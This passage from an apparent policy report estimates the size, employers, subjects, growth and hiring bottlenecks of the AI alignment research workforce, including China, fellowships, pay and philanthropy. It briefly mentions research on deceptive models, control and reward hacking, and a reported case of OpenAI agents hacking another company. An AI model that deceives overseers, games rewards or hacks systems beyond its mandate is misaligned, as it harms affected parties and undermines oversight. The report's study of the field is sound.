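The middle row is the most believable because it uses a count made at the time, but it compares two different lists. The 2025 search covered more organisations, which exaggerates growth, while the omission of independents and other academics hides some. A reasonable estimate is 20 to 30% growth a year, which fits the 28% that McAleese estimated in 2022 using the more realistic assumption of gradual hiring. His 2022 curve projected 484 people for 2025, and he later counted 604.

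McAleese's total rises from 386 in 2022 to 522 in 2023 and about 600 in 2024, then barely changes in 2025. When a reader raised this, he answered that it was only September and that the year's remaining new organisations were not yet in the data. The larger reason for the apparent levelling off is probably that his method can't detect hiring at existing organisations, which can keep the field growing quickly for years after people stop founding new ones.

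McAleese reports that the number of people in non-technical work grew by about 30% a year, but he took that rate from a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage rate. His headline figures, about 100 people in 2022 and 500 in 2025, would mean growth of about 70% a year. Some of that growth is real. For example, the European AI Office, which accounts for 50 of the 500, dates only from 2024. The rest may be the result of including a broader range of organisations.

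### Compared with the people who build AI

A reader of McAleese's 2025 post compared his 21% with separate data on capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, and thought their number was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, alignment research is growing more slowly than the work it is supposed to make safe. If the number of alignment researchers grew by 25% a year and the number of capabilities researchers by 35%, the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers would fall by about 7% a year.

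Zeki's figures, reported by Nolan, show that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, about the same as McAleese's rate for safety. Growth has been much faster at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's alignment team would have to become two and a half times as large every year to keep pace with the rest of the company's research and engineering staff, and OpenAI's would have to double. The teams may have grown that fast, but nobody outside the companies has published counts that would show it. Zeki's numbers also include research scientists and engineers who work on safety, so they don't measure capabilities staff alone.

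The ratio of safety researchers to other AI staff depends heavily on the comparison group. 80,000 Hours thinks that probably fewer than 10,000 people do research on frontier AI, compared with its figure of about 1,000 working on alignment and control, or about one in ten. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, about 35 for each of McAleese's 604 safety researchers. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) counts about 519,000 people in the United States who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, about 860 for each of the 604.

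The first two comparisons are more useful for judging whether safety research can keep up with the systems it studies. The last one isn't false, but it can make alignment look more neglected because most of CSET's half a million people apply AI in ordinary businesses and will never train a frontier model.

### A range for each definition

The ranges below are for late 2026. They are judgements based on all the counts above, not statistical confidence intervals.

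| Definition | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: lasting research post, at least four-fifths alignment, stated purpose | 500–1,000 | People |
| Middle: technical research into whether AI behaves as intended, under any name | 1,000–2,500 | FTEs |
| Wide: substantial paid work on reducing serious harm from AI, or in support of it | 3,000–10,000 | People |

The narrow range is based on McAleese's count of 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). About 80 of those FTEs belong to training programmes, shared research centres, a student group, AI security firms and others whose main work is not alignment research. Another 100 are at organisations that evaluate AI models, and perhaps half of those 100 study misuse or general capabilities. Subtracting these 50 and the earlier 80 leaves about 470. Fifteen months of growth at 21% a year would raise that to about 600 by December 2026, and Olson's count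 suggests that McAleese missed up to 100 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About 700 is therefore a reasonable single guess. The top of the range matches 80,000 Hours' estimate of about 1,000 and leaves some room for researchers at universities and Chinese institutes that McAleese didn't find.

For the middle range, the combined count of about 890 is a better starting point, and growth since then would bring it to about 1,100. Some of Olson's 373 are not researchers and should be subtracted. But the definition also covers interpretability and robustness specialists who don't describe their work as safety, as well as fellows, so every 400 people on three-month programmes would add 100 FTEs. If these specialists are as numerous as the people on McAleese's list, the total would exceed 2,000. The conference data are consistent with that assumption but don't prove it.

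This uncertainty limits what a government could learn from such totals. A programme that moved 200 academics into full-time alignment research would be a success by most standards, but it would increase the middle count by only 8 to 20%, and two people counting the field in the same month could easily differ by more than that. To find out whether the programme had worked, the government would need to record what particular researchers worked on before and after it.

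The range for the wide definition is the least certain. McAleese's total of 1,100 is too low for it, because he set out to count safety organisations and the definition also includes people who work on serious risks elsewhere, such as those who screen for misuse at AI companies. The lower end is based on 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" and the upper end on its limit of 10,000. The total depends on what counts as a "substantial part" of someone's job, and a large technology company could add hundreds of people by interpreting that phrase loosely.

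## Who the researchers are and what they work on

More than half of the technical safety researchers in McAleese's count work at non-profits and small companies rather than at universities or frontier labs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't group organisations by type of employer, but its 604 full-time equivalents are easy to sort by hand. The number of safety researchers at the labs is harder to determine.

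The lowest of the table's three estimates uses only McAleese's figures. The middle one uses his count of 15 people at OpenAI and Olson's count of about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The highest uses Olson's total of 373 for four labs. All three include McAleese's count of five people at Meta.

| Employer | McAleese's figures | With about 190 lab staff | With 378 lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|
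| Frontier labs | 90 (15%) | 190 (27%) | 378 (42%) |
| Non-profits and other companies | 332 (55%) | 332 (47%) | 332 (37%) |
| Universities | 131 (22%) | 131 (19%) | 131 (15%) |
| Government | 51 (8%) | 51 (7%) | 51 (6%) |
| Total | 604 | 704 | 892 |

The labs' share of alignment research in the narrow sense is probably between a quarter and a third, because Olson's figure for OpenAI seems to include a lot of other safety work. The universities' share is just as uncertain. If McAleese missed 100 academics who do safety research under other names, including them would raise that share from 22% to 33%.

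### Inside the organisations

The 332 people at non-profits and smaller companies work for 44 organisations, 29 of which have five people or fewer. The largest are METR (31 people), Apart Research (30), which runs research hackathons, and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). Nearly 50 of the 332 belong to a training programme or a shared research centre.

Universities account for 16 entries, with 131 FTEs in total. Fourteen are research groups or centres, one is a student society at Harvard, and one is a single professor. The biggest is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 people. A government programme would start from this academic base, plus the unlabelled specialists whom nobody has counted.

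The only government bodies on McAleese's technical list are British. The AI Security Institute has 50 people, and ARIA, a research funding agency, has one. His non-technical list includes the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with ten.

The labs divide safety work among many teams, which helps explain why outsiders disagree about how many people do it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names 13 safety teams at Anthropic. Some, such as interpretability and control, clearly do alignment research. Others enforce rules against misuse, study AI's effects on society, or investigate whether models have welfare that matters. xAI's safety teams focus nominally on misuse. Meta describes safety as integrated into its capabilities research, so its safety staff would be hard to count separately. The review puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at every lab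 it compares, and at less than 1% at one.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke sorted the labs' publications by title. The clearest trend was a fall in the share of Anthropic's publications that were about safety, and Finke concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work from around 2023. But Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more, which would lower the share without any cut in safety research. Google DeepMind's share had risen slightly. A reader pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of AI research for other sciences, which makes its safety share lower than it would be if the comparison covered only language models. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a ranking.

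### What the Shallow review's estimates can show

The Shallow review divides technical safety into dozens of research agendas and estimates how many FTEs work on most of them. These are some of the largest and smallest agendas.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a neural network carry out each step of a computation | 100–200 |
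| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors that block jailbreaks and harmful requests | More than 100 |
| Synthetic data for alignment | Use examples and critiques written by AI to train better behaviour | 50–150 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into features that people can recognise | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 10–100 |
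| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds come to share concepts | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study whether an AI that modifies itself would keep its goals | 1–10 |

Adding these ranges together gives a misleading total. The review has 14 agendas that study models from the inside, and their ranges add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs. The upper figure is about 50% higher than McAleese's total for all technical safety. The organisations he lists as specialising in interpretability have only 122 FTEs, although that leaves out interpretability researchers at organisations he lists under other subjects, such as Google DeepMind.

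Adding up the estimates for each agenda may overcount researchers, mainly because one person can work on several agendas. Two of the 14 agendas, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", are each estimated at 30 to 60 FTEs and share most of their named researchers. Adding them gives 60 to 120, but the same 30 to 60 people may be doing both. The total would be right only if the compilers had divided each person's time between agendas. They spent about two hours on each entry, which is hardly enough time to do that.

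Adding the upper ends also assumes that every agenda is as large as it could be, which is very unlikely. The sum would still leave out some large areas, because the review has no estimate for several agendas and its figure of more than 500 people who refine commercial models is too rough to combine with the rest.

The ranges still allow some comparisons. Eight of the review's theoretical agendas have estimates, and their upper ends add up to 73 FTEs, which is less than the lower end for reverse engineering alone. Any double counting would make the theoretical total smaller. The comparison omits agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them, because the review gives no estimate for it. McAleese lists only eight FTEs at organisations that specialise in it, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its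 ten-person technical programme in 2024.

Most researchers work on today's models, and only a few dozen work on theory that might apply to very different ones. Theory may be a good area for recruiting academics, because it costs little and would suit university mathematicians and philosophers. A handful of newcomers would also increase the number of researchers proportionally more there than in any other area, though that alone doesn't show that the work is more useful.

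### How the subjects have changed

Published papers show how the balance has shifted. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics. A language model screened the titles and abstracts for papers that seemed to be about safety or ethics. A second model then checked how central that concern was to each paper and assigned a subject, which left 2,182 safety papers.

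| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (about 19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 17.6% (about 6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| Attacks, defences, removal of capabilities, and evaluations | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 770) |

Interpretability's share of papers fell even though its number of papers grew about twentyfold, because work on attacking and constraining language models grew even faster after chatbots became popular. Agent foundations barely grew. The 2020 percentages are unreliable because there were only 34 safety papers that year, and three more on agent foundations would have raised its share from 18% to about 24%. However, the shift towards language models is too large to be an accident of the small sample.

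The sorting seems fairly reliable. When Silva and Oduro repeated it on a sample with another company's model, the two models agreed on a paper's broad subject 85% of the time. They agreed less on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count, so the totals are less reliable than each subject's share.

A bigger limitation is that main conference programmes leave out much of what alignment researchers write. The study excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It found just two papers on control in six years, while the 2025 edition of the Shallow review alone lists 22 pieces of work. Agent foundations researchers also tend to post their work on forums. The conference data are therefore better evidence of what mainstream AI academics study than of what the whole field does.

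Safety papers rose eightfold, from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, which suggests that many academics have recently taken up the subject. Even at 30% a year, the top of the likely range, the workforce would have grown by only about 70% in those two years. AI tools have made papers quicker to write, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Researchers who aren't on McAleese's list, and who may not work on safety full time, probably wrote many of the new papers. If so, popular models and publishable problems have already drawn academics into parts of the field without a government telling them it was a priority.

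Silva and Oduro counted the papers to show what safety research leaves out. None of the 2,182 papers names Black or African-diaspora communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups. This is partly because their definition of safety classifies most research on bias in language models as ethics. They chose that definition because it resembles the one in the labs' own safety policies. They also checked the wording of abstracts, regardless of how each paper was categorized, and found that researchers hardly ever describe racial harm as a safety problem.

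### The United States and Britain

About 60% of the 604 FTEs at the technical organisations McAleese lists are in the United States and nearly a quarter are in Britain, if each organisation is counted where it has its main office. These shares are approximate because Google DeepMind has offices in both countries and several small organisations have remote staff. The AI Security Institute and DeepMind account for more than half of the British total, so a change in staff numbers at either would noticeably alter Britain's share.

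The universities are even more concentrated. American universities have 106 of the 131 university FTEs, David Krueger's group at Cambridge has 15, and Yaodong Yang's at Peking University has ten. No other country has a university on the list. Universities elsewhere certainly do safety research too, but McAleese set out to list known technical AI safety organisations, and such a list can easily miss academics not already known for this work.

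### The Chinese research community

China is probably the largest omission. Yang's group is the only Chinese entry on McAleese's technical list. The non-technical list has four Chinese organisations with 35 FTEs, so his count includes more than three times as many people in Chinese AI policy as in Chinese technical research. The true ratio is surely very different. Policy organisations that deal with foreign governments have more reason than a university laboratory in Shanghai or Hangzhou to publish in English and call themselves safety organisations.

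The best counts come from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that tracks the field. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key research groups and found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten.

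| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers |
|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 a month |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Submissions bunch up before conference deadlines, so counts from two months are weak evidence of a rate. But deadlines alone can't explain an increase from 15 to 57, and the number of key groups more than doubled over the same two years.

Counts of papers and groups don't directly give the number of full-time researchers. McAleese's university entries average about eight FTEs each. If the 27 or so Chinese groups he didn't list were that size, they would add about 220 people, more than a third of his total. Many of those people probably also work on other AI subjects, so the number who spend at least four-fifths of their research time on alignment is likely to be much lower. Even a quarter of 220 would be 55 people, more than he found at any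 single organisation.

Universities account for a much larger share of safety research groups in China than in the West: 20 of Concordia's 28 key groups (71%), compared with 16 of McAleese's 66 active entries (24%). This is partly because China has few independent non-profits that could employ safety researchers. According to EconoTimes, an October 2026 essay by Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that philanthropy is scarce, full-time posts are rare, and independent researchers have "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily make up the shortfall, since they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. People who want to do this research in China therefore usually need a job at a university or an established institute.

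Chinese companies employ very few safety researchers by comparison. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. The Shallow review names seven main companies, which would mean 35 to 70 people, probably fewer than at Anthropic alone. CMLKevin and Sun teach courses that lab employees attend, so they have good contacts, but they are raising money to help the labs with safety, which gives them a reason to emphasise the shortage. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and regard delays to development as too costly.

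That may be starting to change. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up an alignment and preparedness team in its AI research unit, Seed. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reported that no other frontier lab in China had such a department. ByteDance first sought ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten would be a small team at OpenAI or Anthropic, but if the estimate of five to ten is right, it would at least match the number already doing this work at a typical Chinese competitor.

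### Seniority, training and motives

These counts contain little information about the researchers themselves. McAleese recorded each organisation's name, founding year, subject and size. Silva and Oduro classified papers and collected no personal information beyond authors' names. Neither source gives anyone's age, gender or degree, but both offer some indirect evidence about seniority and training.

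Few of the academics McAleese found can be professors. Twelve of his 16 university entries are groups each led by one named professor, and together they have 95 FTEs. If those totals include the professors, there are about seven students, postdocs and other staff for each professor. The Stanford and Berkeley centres involve several more professors, but the list is unlikely to include many more than 20 or 30 who lead alignment groups, so ten more would be a substantial addition.

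Most authors seem to have technical training, judging by their papers. According to Silva and Oduro, 97% of safety papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences. About 94% used automated measurements of models, 38% analysed what happens inside a model, and only about 1% studied human participants. Psychologists and sociologists would presumably study human participants more often, so they are probably rare among the authors. However, an author's choice of conference doesn't show what field they came from. Max Tegmark, who leads one of the interpretability groups on McAleese's list, is a physicist.

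Researchers' motives are harder to infer. Silva and Oduro, drawing on earlier research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describe AI safety as a close community that developed mainly outside universities and whose members share a commitment to preventing catastrophe. That description fits the field's early history better than it fits the recent conference papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were mainly about control, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, and 37% of the abstracts didn't mention any harm. Some of these researchers may worry a great deal about catastrophe but leave it out of their abstracts, where reviewers expect methods and results. Others may have chosen a jailbreak or interpretability problem because it was interesting, feasible on a university's computers and likely to lead to a publication.

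The best way to tell them apart is to ask them, but the answers would depend on who received the survey. Sending it through safety organisations and training programmes would be cheap and would get a good response, but mostly from people who already identify with the field. To reach the other academics, a government would have to directly contact everyone who has written even one relevant paper.

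## What limits the field's growth now

A field has a talent constraint when employers have useful work and the money to pay for it, but can't find people they are willing to hire. In alignment research, people often use the phrase for any obstacle to growth, which makes it hard to tell four shortages apart: too few suitable applicants, too few jobs, too few people able to supervise newcomers, and too little money or computing power.

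Growth depends mostly on whichever is scarcest: suitable people, money, open jobs or supervisors' time. Suppose 500 suitable people want to start alignment research this year. Employers can afford to pay 300 of them and have opened 200 posts, but their senior staff have time to train only 120. About 120 people will start, and doubling the money would change little until someone found more supervisors. Jobs and money are separate limits because an organisation with enough money to hire may still cap its staff numbers, or nobody may have founded the team that would do the work.

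Extra public funding would have a different effect in each case.

| Scarcest thing | What employers and applicants would notice | Likely effect of extra public funding |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Posts at every level attract few suitable people | Small at first, larger once scholarships have produced graduates |
| Jobs | Good candidates compete for a few posts, although senior staff have time to train more | Large and quick, if the money creates posts |
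| Supervisors | Promising beginners can't find places, and senior posts stay empty | Higher senior pay and more movement between employers, unless the money frees or trains supervisors |
| Money or computing power | Existing teams drop good projects because they can't afford them | Large and quick |

A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can train and employ well in a given period. In the example, that is 120 a year.

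### From a university course to a job

A computer science student who becomes interested in alignment can usually start with a university reading group or a free online course. The next step might be ARENA, a programming bootcamp in London. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), ARENA lasts four or five weeks, covers travel, housing and meals, and publishes its whole curriculum for people who don't get a place. The student could then join SPAR, which pairs beginners with a mentor for a part-time remote project. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round. It had only three employees in January 2026, so these early steps can expand without many more staff.

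Full-time fellowships are much harder to enter. MATS, the largest of them, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round (MATS, 2026). It used a language model to screen out the weakest and score the rest. About 600 people went on to apply to individual mentors, and about 120 got offers. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the forms and tests for an earlier round and not getting in.

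Successful applicants to MATS spend 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor from a lab, non-profit or government institute. MATS provides a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. The stipend alone is nearly twice the weekly pay of a typical American doctoral research assistant in computing. Some fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months.

The fellowship also helps with the job search afterwards. When MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A few fellows go straight to the organisation that trained them. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the first cohort of its fellowship joined the company full time. Others apply for jobs elsewhere, look for a grant to work independently, or start a doctorate or another fellowship.

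### Where 2,000 fellows could go

About 20 research fellowships expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Larkin puts the acceptance rate at 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones and about 1.6% for Anthropic's. Many rejected applicants are presumably unsuitable, and some people may apply to several programmes. Even so, the field is clearly not short of beginners who want to join.

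The field would struggle to employ all the fellows. If about 1,100 FTEs do technical safety research and that number grows by 20 to 30% a year, the field adds 220 to 330 posts annually. If a tenth of the existing staff also leave each year, there are 330 to 440 openings, or one for every five to eight fellows. People who never did a fellowship will take some of those openings. But many fellows are students who don't need a job yet, some take part for only a few hours a week, and some want to work on policy.

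Past fellows have found work more easily than this ratio implies. Kidd, of MATS, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations or teams. If 80% of the 2026 fellows also went to work on AI safety, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than the whole technical workforce on the estimate of 1,100. Unless the field grows far faster than it has so far, a smaller share of fellows will find work in it.

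The 80% figure may also be too high for fellowships in general. MATS is unusually prestigious, so its alumni probably do better than most. Programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people with only a mild interest in safety, are likely to keep fewer of their alumni in the field.

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* also gives a figure of about 80%, based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni from nine fellowships. Clay estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship, so the missing alumni may well be less likely to work in safety. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who worked in safety, and later acknowledged having had no formal definition. The sample also includes fellowships in policy and journalism, so the figure doesn't measure how many people become alignment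 researchers.

An older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (Utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024), received replies from 72 people, 46% of the alumni it studied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment. The true share among all the alumni studied could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were. Independent researchers, who may have had only a short grant to live on, made up 29 of the 78 percentage points.

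These figures don't measure how many alumni would have entered the field without MATS. The program chooses people who already want to do this research and are good at it, so some would surely have entered anyway.

### Why employers want people who need no supervision

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out why so many capable juniors struggle to get hired. The main reason was a shortage of senior staff. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, and an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff. Many employers therefore hire only people who can choose good research questions and work alone from the start.

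A bad hire is especially harmful when supervision is scarce, so these employers strongly prefer people they have already worked with or whom a known safety researcher recommends. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or simply had a very good mentor. Students from departments with no alignment researchers are therefore at a serious disadvantage.

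Beginners need a lot of mentoring. MATS has about 100 mentors for the 120 fellows in each cohort, though the mentors have other jobs and give only part of their time. At the same ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need about 1,700 to 2,100 mentor placements a year. The field doesn't have that many senior researchers, so other programmes must assign more fellows to each mentor, use the same mentors repeatedly or accept less experienced ones.

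The shortage can perpetuate itself. Employers who avoid training juniors now will have fewer seniors to choose from in five years. But a small non-profit that trains them may lose them to a lab at twice the salary, so it bears the cost while another employer gets most of the benefit. Public funding is a standard remedy for that kind of problem, provided it pays for the training itself. AI tools may make the shortage worse. Interviewees found that senior engineers used the tools better than juniors did, and expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

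The interviews are useful evidence of how employers think, but they don't measure how large the shortage is. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and the write-up summarises impressions without saying how many interviewees held each view. MATS was also raising money for its own training programme. Some larger organisations did have enough supervisors to take more people, but couldn't get approval for the posts.

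Applicants tend to blame the hiring process. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months because employers often preferred leaving them empty to risking a bad hire.

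Most of these professionals had backgrounds in areas such as policy, operations and law, and many came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in hiring, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. Their experience still matters for interpreting the MATS interviews. If employers reject people who could do the job, part of the apparent shortage of senior staff comes from employers' caution, and better hiring could reduce it at little cost. That seems more likely for managers and policy staff than for people who can set the direction of alignment research, because few candidates from other fields would arrive with the knowledge to do that.

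### How lab pay draws people away

The people who could supervise newcomers are also the ones the frontier labs most want to hire. The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publications of about 42,000 American AI researchers to government employment records.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of the top 1% in industry (2015 dollars) | $595,000 in 2001 | $1.94 million in 2021 |
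| Earnings of the top 1% in universities (2015 dollars) | $301,000 in 2001 | $392,000 in 2021 |
| AI academics who moved to industry each year | 2.2% around 2010 | 3.4% by the early 2020s |
| The same, for those under 40 | about 4.4% in 2010 | 6.6% in 2021 |

At a rate of 6.6% a year, about a third of a group of young academics would leave for industry within six years, roughly the time an assistant professor has to earn tenure. About 70% of the academics who did leave were still in industry five years later.

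Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics in the same field who moved between universities at a similar age. Those who went to industry earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had followed the other group's, and three years after the move they published about 64% fewer papers a year. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes the comparison more convincing, but people who chose industry may already have been planning to publish less.

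The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover AI research in general. Top pay has since risen much further. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Few alignment researchers will ever get such an offer, but an ordinary lab salary is already several times an academic one.

Computing power also attracts people to AI companies. Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs,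 according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese technology article.

A professor who moves to a lab's safety team is still an alignment researcher, and may do better work there. The move mainly hurts students, who lose a supervisor, and public knowledge, because labs publish less. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, adds that society could lose the independent expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

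Departures only partly explain why universities have too few AI professors, since just 3.4% of AI academics leave each year. An earlier CSET report, described by CompTIA, found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers but that universities hadn't hired enough of them to keep up with student demand. If that is still true, new academic posts in alignment would attract good candidates even at academic pay.

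Non-profits have responded by paying more. MATS now offers independent researchers residencies of 6 to 24 months with annual pay of $155,000 to $285,000, but takes at most 30 people a year. Higher pay can keep good people in the non-profit sector, but when senior researchers are scarce, an employer that raises pay often hires them from another alignment team.

### Private money in 2026

Charitable funding has grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest charitable funder. Its head of AI grantmaking reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and efforts to expand the field, and will probably commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $1 billion would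 pay for 2,000 researchers for a year. The actual number will be much lower, because many grants last several years and some of the money goes to other work.

The largest of these grants went to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that combines alignment theory with experiments and plans to automate much of the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution promises pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, but can't match the shares that labs give their staff.

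Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an existing research non-profit, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. The new organisation therefore began with senior researchers who already worked in the field. It will enlarge the field if it trains new people or hires them from other subjects, and if the founders' old employers can replace them. The conditions on the $52 million suggest that Coefficient Giving also saw hiring as uncertain.

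Coefficient Giving says its main limit is now staff time. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that when a team hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. His organisation had closed an open call for proposals to give staff more time to look for founders. The closure is unfortunate for academics, who are used to applying through open calls.

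The blogger Scott Alexander wasn't persuaded. He replied that he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why funders didn't pay them. Muehlhauser answered that some groups were waiting for a review, some wanted money from other donors, and some had plans that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard. Another reader calculated that there were only about 28 safety staff for each grantmaker, which didn't sound overwhelming. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the field was larger than the reader assumed and that finding founders takes far longer than renewing grants. Both sides could be right, because money is plentiful overall but reaches good projects slowly.

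Future donations depend heavily on the share prices of AI companies. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has forecast that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

A lasting fall in AI share prices would shrink the donations that safety non-profits are counting on. A rise would bring them more money, but would also increase the value of the shares that labs can offer to researchers the non-profits want to hire. Donors who hold these shares may also lose money if a safety group's findings damage one of the companies. Redwood Research, for example, received the $36 million grant in the article's title and later helped OpenAI investigate how its own agents had hacked another company.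 Tax-funded grants don't depend on AI shares in the same way, although government budgets also get cut.

### Which shortage affects whom

| Kind of worker | What is scarcest | What extra money would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Students and recent graduates | Supervisors, then junior posts | Help if it pays for supervisors' time, but produce more unemployed fellows if it only pays for courses |
| Senior alignment researchers | The researchers themselves | Raise pay and move people between employers, with slow growth from other fields |
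| Professors who work on other subjects | Research money and computing power, along with the time needed to switch | Bring some into alignment, if the grants are large and long enough |
| Experienced managers and policy staff | Employers willing to take a chance on them | Help little unless hiring improves |

The first two rows are based on the MATS interviews and the number of people competing for fellowships, so they are fairly secure. The third is more of a guess, because almost all the evidence comes from people already in or near the field. Professors outside the field don't appear in fellowship statistics, and nobody has asked a representative group of them what would make them switch.

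Professors matter because they can supervise. The university groups on McAleese's list have about seven students, postdocs and other staff per professor, so ten professors who brought groups of that size into alignment would create about 70 supervised places. The professors would first have to learn the subject well enough to guide others. Seventy places would still be few compared with 2,000 fellows, but MATS offers only 120 places per cohort, and those last three months, while a professor typically supervises a doctoral student for several years.

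## What a national priority designation is, and what governments have done

A government that wanted to draw professors into alignment could start by naming it a national priority, which means officially stating that it ranks above other research subjects. Such a designation can bring money, posts or rules, but some bring nothing. People use the phrase "national priority designation" for at least five different measures.

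| Measure | What it commits a government to do |
|---|---|
| Statement in a strategy | Nothing, unless it gives a named body a task |
| Priority list for budgeting | Agencies explain how their spending plans reflect the list |
| Earmarked funding | An agency spends a set sum on the subject |
| Dedicated institute | The government pays staff and running costs every year |
| Talent measures | The government pays for studentships, approves new degrees or admits foreign researchers |

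National strategies tend to cover dozens of subjects without giving each one a budget. A commitment in a strategy matters most when it names who must act. For example, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned one agency to start a research programme on AI control and related subjects, and the agency did so.

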